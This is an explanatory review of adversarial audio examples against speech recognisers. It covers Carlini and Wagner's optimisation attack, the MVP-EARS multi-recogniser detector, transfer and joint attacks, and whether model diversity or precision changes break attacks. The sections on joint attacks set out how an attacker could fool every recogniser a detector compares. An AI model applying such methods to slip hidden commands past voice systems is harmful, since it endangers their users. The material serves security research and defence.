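# Does diversity among speech recognisers make them harder to fool with one adversarial recording?

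## What does it mean for one recording to fool several speech recognisers?

A speech recogniser, or automatic speech recognition system, turns recorded speech into text. Recognisers take dictation, caption videos, transcribe meetings and pass spoken commands to phones and household devices. The best of them get around two words in a hundred wrong on English audiobooks recorded in good conditions, according to a chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). But an attacker can add a faint, deliberately computed disturbance, called a perturbation, to a recording so that a person still hears the original sentence while the recogniser outputs something else. The altered recording is called an adversarial example.

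Much of the later work builds on Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They had full access to DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser maintained by Mozilla. They took 100 recorded sentences, picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each, and made DeepSpeech produce every one of them. They attacked only one recogniser, but many others are in use, with different designs and training. A recording tuned to the faults of one might not affect the rest. That depends on how the recognisers differ and on what counts as "fooling several".

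### From waveform to text

Digital audio is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second, and an attacker can change every one of them slightly. Before passing audio to a neural network, most recognisers cut the waveform into short overlapping windows and measure each window's energy in a set of frequency bands. The bands are spaced according to the mel scale, which follows the uneven sensitivity of human hearing, and the logarithms of their energies are called log-mel features. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes the original version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, which used 80 bands and a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. DeepSpeech uses mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which add a cosine transform to condense the band energies into a smaller set of numbers. The network in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) takes in the raw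 waveform, and its first layers learn during training what to extract from it. The same perturbation can therefore reach the networks of two recognisers in different forms.

The acoustic network then estimates from the features which sounds or characters the speaker produced. DeepSpeech uses a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one frame of audio to the next. Most newer systems use transformers, which can relate each frame to every other frame in the clip. Networks also vary in size, and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) lists standard sizes for the wav2vec 2.0 type with 12, 24 or 48 transformer layers and from 90 million to a billion parameters.

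Speech recognisers commonly turn audio into a transcript in one of two ways. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) model predicts a character or a blank for each short stretch of audio, then merges repeats and drops the blanks, so that "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper encodes the audio, then generates the transcript one token at a time, each depending on the audio and the tokens before it. An early wrong word can therefore cause errors in later ones, which has no direct counterpart in a CTC model's frame-by-frame predictions. In older hybrid systems, the network only estimates probabilities for small phonetic units, and a search through a graph built from a pronunciation lexicon and a grammar finds the words. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) attacked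 Kaldi, a toolkit that works this way.

Many systems finally apply a language model, which scores candidate transcripts by how plausible they are as text. Systems can also differ in how they search for a transcript. A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol at each step, while a beam search keeps several candidate transcripts as it goes. Carlini and Wagner refined their attack to make the perturbations quieter, but the refined version guaranteed success only against a greedy decoder. When the same network used beam search, the transcript often moved towards the target phrase without matching it.

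Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, sort differences between recognisers into architecture, parameters and training data. Architecture covers the features, layers, output method and decoder. Parameters are the numbers that the network has learned. Two copies of one design, trained on the same data, can end up with different parameters because training began from different random numbers (a different "seed"). The number format used for computation also fits best under parameters. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, describe three common formats: FP32, which stores a number in 32 bits; FP16, which uses 16 bits and has fewer digits and a narrower range; and BF16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps roughly the range of FP32 by giving up digits. A recogniser can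 run the same learned numbers in any of these formats, with slightly different rounding at every step. Training data includes the transcribed speech and any unlabelled audio used in self-supervised pretraining, before the network learned to transcribe.

Recognisers can differ in one of these three ways without differing in the others, and a different product name guarantees none of them. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public comparison that by March 2026 covered 86 systems from 26 organisations. About 32 per cent of the open models in it derive from Whisper's pretrained encoder, its architecture or both. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a CTC recogniser and a transformer-decoder recogniser with quite different output stages, but both started from pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoders, so much of what they learned about sound has a common origin.

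### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Write x for the original recording, δ for the perturbation, f for the recogniser and t for the text that the attacker wants. Let L be a loss, a number that shrinks as the recogniser's output gets closer to t. In the form that Olivier and colleagues use, the attack is an optimisation problem:

minimise over δ: L(f(x + δ), t) + c‖δ‖², with |δₖ| < ε for every sample k.

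The first term rewards the wrong transcript. The second penalises the total energy of the perturbation, and the constant c sets how heavily it counts. The limit ε is a ceiling on the change to any single sample. (Carlini and Wagner attach c to the loss instead, so a large c has the opposite effect there.)

The attacker solves this with the method used to train a network, except that the parameters stay fixed and the recording is adjusted. In each round, as Schönherr and colleagues describe it, the attacker measures the loss, calculates its gradient (how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value), and changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Carlini and Wagner ran up to 5,000 rounds, which took about an hour on one graphics card for a single example. They used the loss that CTC models are trained with, which is the negative logarithm of the total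 probability of all frame-by-frame spellings that collapse to the target phrase. With this loss, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance where each character goes in the audio.

All this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box setting, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients.

### When does an attack count as a success?

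A targeted attack succeeds only if the recogniser outputs the attacker's words, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any badly wrong transcript. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) explains that an untargeted attack needs only two changes to the formula. The attacker replaces the target transcript t with the correct one and reverses the sign of the loss, so that the optimiser drives the output away from the correct transcript.

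The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in a reference text. Suppose a speaker says "call me after lunch" and the attacker wants "unlock the back door". One recogniser transcribes the altered recording as "unlock the back door please". Compared with the attacker's target, this has one insertion, so the WER is 1/4, or 25 per cent. Compared with the speaker's words, it has four substitutions and one insertion, so the WER is 5/4, or 125 per cent. A second recogniser transcribes the same recording as "call me after launch", which has a WER of 100 per cent against the target and 25 per cent against the speaker's words.

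Whether the recording fooled both recognisers depends on how success is scored. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly, and by that rule the recording fooled neither. Olivier and colleagues give partial credit. Their targeted success rate is one minus the WER against the target, with a minimum of zero, which gives 75 per cent for the first recogniser and zero for the second. Their untargeted success rate is the WER against the correct transcript, capped at 100 per cent, which gives 100 per cent for the first and 25 per cent for the second. Success rates from two experiments are hard to compare without knowing which of these rules each experiment used.

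A loud enough noise will defeat any recogniser, so the loudness of the perturbation has to be measured too. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power of the speech divided by the power of the perturbation. A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation relative to the speech. Suppose the speech has a typical amplitude of 3,000 on the 16-bit scale, which runs to about 32,000, and the perturbation has a typical amplitude of 95. The amplitude ratio is about 32, the power ratio is about 1,000, and the SNR is 30 dB. If the perturbation grows to 300, the power ratio drops to 100 and the SNR to 20 dB. Carlini and Wagner compared peak amplitudes rather than power and put the perturbation first, so their average of −31 dB is roughly comparable to an SNR of 31 dB but is not the same quantity. Neither figure measures how audible the perturbation is. Chen,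 Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, point out that SNR measures the change to the signal, not how people perceive it, and Schönherr and colleagues could place their perturbations where louder sounds at nearby frequencies mask them.

### Transfer, surrogates and joint attacks

For a given recording, ceiling ε and rule for success, let F₁ be the set of permitted perturbations that fool recogniser 1, F₂ the set that fool recogniser 2, and so on. Raising the ceiling can only enlarge these sets. Requiring a recogniser to output chosen words, rather than make any bad error, will normally shrink them.

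Suppose the attacker computes a perturbation against recogniser 1 without considering recogniser 2. The result lies in F₁, and if it also lies in F₂, the adversarial example has transferred. Perturbations made on recogniser 1 may often transfer to recogniser 2 even if those made on 2 seldom transfer to 1. Whether an example transfers also depends on which member of F₁ the optimiser finds. The penalty on energy pulls the search towards the faintest perturbation that still works, which lies near the edge of the set. Carlini and Wagner found that slight random noise was enough to spoil their faintest examples, and that they could make more robust ones by allowing the perturbation to be roughly 10 dB louder.

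An attacker without access to recogniser 2 may still try to improve the odds of fooling it. The obvious way is to attack a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for recogniser 2, and to choose the surrogate and attack settings to make transfer more likely. Olivier and colleagues added together the losses of two surrogates and used a third model to decide which version of the perturbation to keep. The aim is to find a perturbation that fools several known models at once, in the hope that it is more likely to fool an unknown one.

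Whether F₁ and F₂ have any member in common is a separate question. An attacker with access to both recognisers can search for a common member directly by minimising the sum of their losses, which is called a joint attack. Pizarro and colleagues give an objective of this type for one model at several numerical precisions, using the average of the losses. The same formula is used for a group of surrogates. An experiment tests a joint attack if the recogniser on which the researchers report success was included in the sum, and transfer if it was not.

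One recording can fool two recognisers even if attacks on either one never transfer to the other. Suppose recogniser 1 fails once the perturbation's component along some direction u₁ reaches b, and recogniser 2 fails once the component along a perpendicular direction u₂ reaches b. The faintest perturbation that defeats recogniser 1 is b·u₁, which has no component along u₂ and so does nothing to recogniser 2. Likewise, b·u₂ defeats only recogniser 2. Yet b·u₁ + b·u₂ defeats both, at twice the power (3 dB more). If the ceiling allows this perturbation, F₁ and F₂ intersect even though neither of the faintest attacks transfers. Real recognisers are much less regular than this (Carlini and Wagner could not produce targeted examples with a single step along the gradient), so the 3 dB is not an estimate of the extra power a joint attack needs in practice. But for real recognisers too, a failure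 to transfer does not rule out a joint attack. This matters particularly for a detector that compares the transcripts of several recognisers, because an attacker who knows about the detector has every reason to target them all.

A single recording that fools both recognisers proves that the sets overlap. If a search finds no such recording, the sets may still overlap, because the search may have been too weak.

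### Why researchers expected transfer

The expectation came from image recognition, where researchers had seen adversarial pictures made for one classifier mislead others with very different designs. Abdullah and colleagues call transfer a cornerstone of most attacks on images. They report the hypothesis that if each model makes errors over a large volume of possible inputs, those volumes, which correspond to the sets above, may overlap a good deal. But even for images, transfer was less successful when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Zeng and colleagues cite an attack built on a group of surrogate classifiers whose targeted examples transferred to three other networks at rates of 40, 24 and 11 per cent.

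There was no guarantee that speech would behave the same way. An image classifier usually works on raw pixels and picks one label, whereas a speech recogniser may pass the sound through a fixed feature formula and has to get a whole sequence right. Carlini and Wagner noted the belief that transfer is a fundamental property of neural networks and listed transfer for audio among their open questions. They asked whether one could generate a single δ such that fᵢ(x + δ) = y for multiple classifiers fᵢ. They called this transferability, but taken literally, the question is whether the sets of δ that work on each classifier intersect.

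## Where did the idea that diversity protects come from, and how was it tested?

In the 1970s, engineers looked for ways to keep critical software working despite faults that testing had missed. One proposal, from 1977, was multiversion programming, or N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and a voter takes the majority's output. The scheme depends on the teams making different mistakes, so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one.

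Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to speech. They argued that Google's and Amazon's recognisers are in effect independently written programs for the same specification, turning audio into text. An adversarial example is then like an exploit, an input that takes advantage of a flaw in one program. If the other programs don't have the flaw, they will output something else, and the disagreement reveals the attack. The team built a detector, MVP-EARS, on this principle, described it in a short paper in December 2018 and extended it considerably for a conference in 2019.

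### How the detector works

MVP-EARS sends every recording simultaneously to a target recogniser, which the user relies on and the attacker wants to fool, and to one or more auxiliary recognisers. The target was always Mozilla's DeepSpeech v0.1.0. The main auxiliaries were DeepSpeech v0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe.

In one of their examples, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker wants "a sight for sore eyes". DeepSpeech v0.1.0 outputs the attacker's phrase, while Google and Amazon output "I wish you wouldn't". DeepSpeech v0.1.1 outputs "I wish you live", which matches neither phrase and is far from v0.1.0's transcript.

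The detector has to distinguish this kind of disagreement from the ordinary kind, since two good recognisers often differ over a word or a spelling. It first replaces each word with a code for its pronunciation (phonetic encoding), so that different spellings of the same sound match. Then it compares the target's transcript with each auxiliary's using the Jaro-Winkler measure, which counts the characters that two strings have in roughly the same places, subtracts for characters in the wrong order and adds a bonus if the strings begin alike. The score runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated English sentences score well above 0 because they share many letters and spaces. For example, "a sight for sore eyes" and "I wish you wouldn't" score about 0.55 without the phonetic step.

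Finally, a classifier takes the scores, one per auxiliary, and labels the recording as genuine or adversarial. Zeng and colleagues tried three standard types of classifier and got similar results. The figures below are for the support vector machine, which learns a boundary between the two groups of scores.

The phonetic step reduced false alarms with some measures. With Google and Amazon as the auxiliaries and the Jaccard index, a simpler measure of overlap, the detector raised false alarms on 38 of 480 genuine recordings without phonetic encoding and on 3 with it. The step can't remove every harmless difference, though. In their first paper, Zeng and colleagues traced one false alarm to a recording that DeepSpeech transcribed as "SEVENTEEN SEVENTEEN" and Google as "1717", because DeepSpeech's alphabet has no digits.

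Because of how it scores similarity, the detector will also probably miss an attack whose command resembles what the speaker said, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. They regard limiting attackers to similar commands as progress, since earlier attacks could hide any command in any recording. But a small change of wording can reverse a command. "Turn it on" and "turn it off" score about 0.94 when compared as plain letters, which is above the fixed cut-offs of 0.82 to 0.88 that Zeng and colleagues used in their simple detectors.

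### How well it did

The test set had 2,400 genuine recordings and 2,400 adversarial examples. The genuine recordings came from the cleaner-audio part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Of the adversarial examples, 1,800 were white-box. Carlini and Wagner had supplied 990 of these, and Zeng and colleagues made the other 810 in the same way. The remaining 600 came from a black-box method that combines a genetic algorithm with estimates of the gradient. That method took 90 minutes per example, compared with 18 for the white-box attack. It also changed the audio more and could insert only two words. All 2,400 adversarial examples had been made against DeepSpeech v0.1.0, and all fooled it.

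Zeng and colleagues split the data into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table gives their error rates as counts per 10,000.

| Auxiliary recognisers | Accuracy | False alarms per 10,000 genuine recordings | Missed attacks per 10,000 adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech v0.1.1 | 99.56% | 38 | 50 |
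| Google | 98.92% | 171 | 46 |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 25 | 34 |
| DeepSpeech v0.1.1 and Google | 99.75% | 29 | 21 |
| DeepSpeech v0.1.1 and Amazon | 99.86% | 8 | 21 |
| Google and Amazon | 99.82% | 8 | 29 |
| All three | 99.88% | 4 | 21 |

Accuracy fell below 80 per cent with Kaldi as the auxiliary, on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. Zeng and colleagues attributed this to Kaldi's poor transcripts of ordinary speech. If an auxiliary often mistranscribes genuine recordings, its transcripts will differ from the target's whether or not there is an attack.

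The accuracy figures understate how much the false alarms matter. If a household gave a voice assistant 20 commands a day, the detector would reject a genuine command about every three days using Google alone, and about once in four months using all three auxiliaries. The second rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error in 2,400 recordings (0.04 per cent). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 to about 23 per 10,000.

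Half of the test recordings were adversarial, but hardly any would be in daily use. If one command in 10,000 were an attack, the best version of the detector would raise about four false alarms for every real one, and the version with Google alone would raise about 171.

Real commands are also noisier than audiobooks. An experiment that Zeng and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests how noise might affect the detector. They added noise to 118 clear recordings at an SNR of −6 dB, which gave the noise four times the power of the speech. People could still recognise the words, but the recogniser's WER rose above 80 per cent. With the cut-off set to allow about 5 per cent false alarms on clean speech, the detector flagged more than 90 per cent of the noisy recordings. Zeng and colleagues count this as success against untargeted attacks. But the noise wasn't designed to fool a recogniser,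 so the result is also a false-alarm rate of over 90 per cent for people talking in a very loud place.

The detector worked well on attack methods it had not seen in training. Classifiers trained only on white-box examples caught at least 99.17 per cent of the black-box ones, and those trained only on black-box examples caught at least 99.89 per cent of the white-box ones. Detectors with one auxiliary recogniser and a cut-off set from genuine recordings alone missed at most 4 of the 2,400 adversarial examples, but raised roughly 390 to 475 false alarms per 10,000. Running DeepSpeech v0.1.1 in parallel as the second recogniser added only 0.065 seconds to an average of 8.8 seconds per recording.

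### Attacking two recognisers in turn

Zeng and colleagues also tried to make recordings that would fool two recognisers. They used the method from CommanderSong, a 2018 attack that hides commands for Kaldi in music. The attacker first makes a recording that Kaldi transcribes as the command, then uses it as the starting point for Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, with the same command as the target. The resulting recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. Zeng and colleagues then chained the white-box attack on DeepSpeech v0.1.0 with the black-box attack on v0.1.1, but none of the resulting recordings fooled both versions.

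These failures are less surprising given that the second attack's loss contains no term for the first recogniser, so nothing stops the search from undoing the first attack. To the first recogniser, the second perturbation is extra noise, and slight noise was enough to spoil Carlini and Wagner's faintest examples. If the two recognisers failed along perpendicular directions, the second perturbation would leave the first one's effect alone and attacking in turn would work. The experiments therefore show that attacks on real recognisers interfere with each other more than that, but they don't rule out a joint attack, which Zeng and colleagues didn't try.

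In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues kept the attack the same and changed one setting in the Kaldi recogniser, the frame-subsampling factor, from 1 to 3. This setting relates the rate at which the network produces outputs to the rate at which audio frames come in. CommanderSong's examples had fooled the original Kaldi model, but they failed on the variant. However, changing the timing of a trained recogniser may damage all of its transcripts, in which case the failure would be little evidence that a small difference between recognisers can stop an attack. Zeng and colleagues give no figure for the variant's accuracy on ordinary speech, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

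### Simulated attacks on several recognisers

Zeng and colleagues had no recordings that fooled several recognisers, so they simulated them. Their classifier takes only similarity scores as input, not audio, so they could make up the scores that such a recording would produce. If a recording makes both the target and Google output "open the front door", the two transcripts will agree about as well as they would for a genuine recording of that sentence. The researchers therefore put the scores from genuine recordings in one pool and those from adversarial examples in another. To simulate an attack that fools the target and Google but not Amazon or DeepSpeech v0.1.1, they drew Google's score at random from the genuine pool and the other two scores from the adversarial pool.

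They made 2,400 such sets of scores for each of six combinations. The attack fools the target and one auxiliary in three of the combinations, and the target and two auxiliaries in the other three. When they trained and tested the classifier on the same combination, accuracy was between 96.46 and 99.25 per cent.

Detection could be much worse when an attack fooled a combination of recognisers that was new to the classifier. A classifier trained on attacks that fool both Google and Amazon caught only 10.08 per cent of those that fool DeepSpeech v0.1.1 and Google, and 16.04 per cent of those that fool DeepSpeech v0.1.1 and Amazon. In every attack in its training data, DeepSpeech v0.1.1 was the one that disagreed with the target, so the classifier probably learned to rely on the score comparing those two. That score looks normal if the attack fools DeepSpeech v0.1.1 as well. The classifier trained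 on the original adversarial examples, which fool only the target, caught between 30 and 65 per cent of the attacks that fool two auxiliaries.

Zeng and colleagues then trained one classifier on all three combinations in which two auxiliaries fail. It caught all the simulated attacks that fool only one auxiliary and missed about 2 per cent of those that fool two. False alarms rose to 347 per 10,000, nearly ninety times the rate of the best ordinary version. The researchers describe the system as able to detect transferable attacks before anyone has made them, provided that at least one recogniser is not fooled.

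This experiment tests the classifier rather than the recognisers. Each score comes from a recogniser that the attack has fooled either completely or not at all, whereas a real attack might partly fool an auxiliary, just enough for its transcript to resemble the target's. The experiment also did not include the case in which the attack fools every auxiliary. Every score would then come from the genuine pool, and a classifier that uses only scores could not tell the attack from ordinary speech.

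### Was it diversity that protected the target?

DeepSpeech v0.1.1 has the same architecture as v0.1.0, five layers with a recurrent fourth layer, and Zeng and colleagues describe the changes as improvements to the implementation. As an auxiliary, v0.1.1 missed about 12 of the 2,400 adversarial examples, compared with 11 for Google and 8 for Amazon, and the variation between test rounds was large enough to account for those gaps. This suggests that protection does not depend on deep differences between recognisers. A more different system can even be a worse auxiliary: Google's overall accuracy was lower than v0.1.1's because its transcripts of genuine speech differed from the target's more often.

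Zeng and colleagues concluded that users could choose an auxiliary recogniser without worrying about how similar it is to the target. That fairly summarises what happened with these examples, but it is hard to reconcile with their original explanation, which attributed the protection to diversity of architecture, parameters and training data. The results fit better with the idea that the adversarial examples were fragile. An attacker had fitted each one closely to a single recogniser's parameters, and almost any change was enough to break it. Later experiments examine how small that change can be, using retrained copies of one network and the same network run at a different numerical precision.

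An attacker who also targeted the auxiliary could easily include DeepSpeech v0.1.1, because Mozilla published the trained model. Google's and Amazon's recognisers are harder to include, largely because their owners keep the parameters secret. Zeng and colleagues mention this secrecy as an advantage of commercial systems. Secrecy protects in a different way from diversity, and their experiments can't separate the two effects.

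### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Software engineers had already tested the assumption that Zeng and colleagues borrowed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. The students worked separately from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

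Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. The question was how often several would fail on the same input. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that none fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

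The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. They observed 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California also failed on every one of them.

The students had not copied from each other. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people went wrong in the same places. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many of the coinciding failures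 came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The programs failed together because these faults affected the same kind of input.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and a system of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, that system would have failed on about one. Diversity helped a good deal, but anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiversion programming is useless, and in their reply they complain about readers who thought they had. In their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly conclude that diverse versions can be expected to bring some gain in reliability, but that its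 size is disputed and hard to measure for any particular system.

The result also held when AI coding agents wrote the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave agents the original specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program,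 which accounted for more than half of the 387.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models therefore helped, but their failures were still far from independent.

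All of these programs failed by accident, so the figures can't be applied to speech recognisers under attack. But the analogy assumes that systems built by different teams don't share a weakness, and the figures do undermine that assumption.

### Detection needs only one disagreement

A good defence of MVP-EARS is that it never takes a vote. When three programs vote, two wrong ones are enough to produce a wrong result, but a detector can raise the alarm as soon as one auxiliary disagrees with the target. Knight and Leveson describe two earlier systems that compared pairs of programs in this way, without having to determine which program was right. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

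Judged by that standard, the 1986 figures look much better. No more than 8 of the 27 programs ever failed together, so at least 19 always gave a correct output that would have exposed the failure. Two programs can also fail on the same input and produce different wrong outputs. One of Knight and Leveson's critics objected that a multiversion system gives a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority has still failed, because it can't continue to provide its service. That reply doesn't apply to a detector, because two different wrong outputs still raise the alarm. Such disagreements are likely in speech recognition, where a sentence can be transcribed wrongly in many ways. Even the wrong transcript "I wish you live" would have revealed the attack.

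Raising the alarm at every disagreement causes more false alarms. If the three single-auxiliary detectors in the table were combined so that any one of them could raise the alarm, genuine recordings would trigger it between 171 and 234 times per 10,000, depending on how far the false alarms overlap. The detector with all three auxiliaries has only 4 false alarms per 10,000 because it weighs the scores together, but for the same reason it misses the simulated attacks when only one auxiliary disagrees. A user can't have both the lowest false-alarm rate in the table and a guarantee that an attack will be detected if it fails to fool just one recogniser.

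A bigger difficulty is how the inputs arise. Knight and Leveson drew theirs at random, and two or more of their programs failed together on about one input in 800. That rarity protects a system when nobody is attacking it. An attacker who can search for bad inputs needs to find only one, and with the pair of programs from Virginia and California, any input that broke the first would have broken the second too. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, note that diversity is less accepted in security than in reliability, and that many people doubt its value against deliberate attack. They nevertheless argue that it is valid to reason about attackers using probability. For speech recognisers, the relevant probability would be the chance that a determined attacker succeeds in a joint attack, by finding a recording on which the target and every auxiliary output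 the same command.

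## How small a difference is enough to break an attack?

DeepSpeech v0.1.1 exposed attacks on v0.1.0 about as well as Google's and Amazon's recognisers did, even though the two DeepSpeech versions share a design. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues tested recognisers that were even more alike. They trained DeepSpeech repeatedly with the same data and settings, and checked whether adversarial examples made on one copy would fool the others.

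### Retraining the same recogniser

They first trained nine copies on LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed. The copies took about two days each to train and reached a word error rate of 8 per cent. The researchers picked 98 test recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran 1,000 rounds of Carlini and Wagner's attack on them, with 11 target phrases such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They kept faint examples, which only just produced the phrase, and louder ones, for which the attacked network gave the phrase a high probability.

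This produced 17,243 adversarial examples, and none of them transferred. The attacker's phrase did not even appear among the ten most likely transcripts of any other copy. Abdullah and colleagues then trained nine more copies using the same seed as well, so that an attacker would know everything about how the target was trained. The same examples failed again. (The captions to the results mention only one same-seed copy, so it is unclear how many took part in the test.)

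The experiment was smaller than the number of examples suggests. The 98 recordings and 11 phrases give only 1,078 pairings, with about 16 examples each, and many of those examples came from successive rounds of one attack. But none of the hundreds of separate attacks transferred, which is still strong evidence that this method rarely transfers, even to a near-copy.

Abdullah and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the perturbation in each round and cuts it back if it exceeds a fixed limit. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, PGD doesn't penalise the perturbation's energy, so it doesn't seek the faintest perturbation. None of the 239,968 examples they made this way transferred either, although the attacked network gave each target phrase a probability above 0.9.

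Some attacks did transfer when the researchers made the task much easier. They targeted the transcript that the network already ranked second most likely, rather than a command. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With these targets, 6.5 per cent of the faint examples and 40 per cent of the loud ones transferred. With the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3 and 31 per cent. These barely count as attacks, since another copy trained on the same data probably ranks the same near-misses highly without any perturbation. The difference between faint and loud examples is more informative.

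Abdullah and colleagues counted a transfer only if the transcript contained the attacker's whole phrase, and they did not report how wrong the other transcripts were. This is an important gap in the experiment, because an attack that produced most of the phrase would have counted as a failure.

### Why the same seed can give a different model

Two training runs with the same seed, data and settings can end in different models because of rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the usual 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the computer rounds away the 1 in the first sum. Subtracting the two large numbers first and then adding the 1 gives 1.

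A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines the partial results can vary from run to run, so the totals can differ slightly. These differences can grow during training because each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the initial parameters was enough to produce a vastly different final model.

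In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained an image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 2.0 percentage points with the same seed and 2.7 with different ones, so fixing the seed removed only about a quarter of the spread. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 training runs of a small graph network without random initialisation each ended with different parameters, though with similar losses. Software can force a fixed order of operations, but doing so in that experiment raised the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. Fixing the order also doesn't help across different types of graphics processor (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024), and models trained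 on different types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

None of these three experiments used a speech recogniser, but they make it plausible that Abdullah and colleagues' same-seed copies differed internally as much as copies with different seeds. The researchers explain their result the same way. Two such copies are made in nearly the same way and transcribe ordinary speech nearly equally well, but their parameters are not nearly identical.

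### One trained model, three number formats

Pizarro and colleagues trained a recogniser once, attacked it, and then ran the same learned parameters in another number format.

FP32 has 23 bits for a number's digits, FP16 has 10 and BF16 has 7. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart in FP32, 0.001 in FP16 and 0.008 in BF16. A recogniser seldom runs entirely in one format. The software converts some operations to the shorter format, and the hardware often multiplies numbers in that format but adds up the products in a longer one. Pizarro and colleagues changed only the computation format, which is the setting users can control.

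Changing the numerical precision made almost no difference to most models on genuine speech. A CTC model trained at FP32 had a WER of 2.04 per cent on clean LibriSpeech recordings at FP32 and FP16, and 2.05 per cent at BF16. The one clear exception was a recurrent encoder-decoder model trained at FP16, whose WER rose from 2.92 to 5.75 per cent at BF16.

Adversarial examples were much more sensitive. Pizarro and colleagues made 100 examples for each model with 4,000 rounds of Carlini and Wagner's attack, using a different target sentence for each recording. For the models trained and attacked at FP32, every example produced its exact target at that precision. The table gives the results at the other two precisions. A sentence counts as wrong if it differs from the attacker's target by even one word, and WER is measured against the same target.

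| Recogniser | Wrong sentences at FP16 | WER at FP16 | Wrong sentences at BF16 | WER at BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 28% | 6% | 83% | 26% |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 48% | 22% | 77% | 34% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 35% | 25% | 57% | 44% |
| Whisper | 72% | 79% | 61% | 66% |

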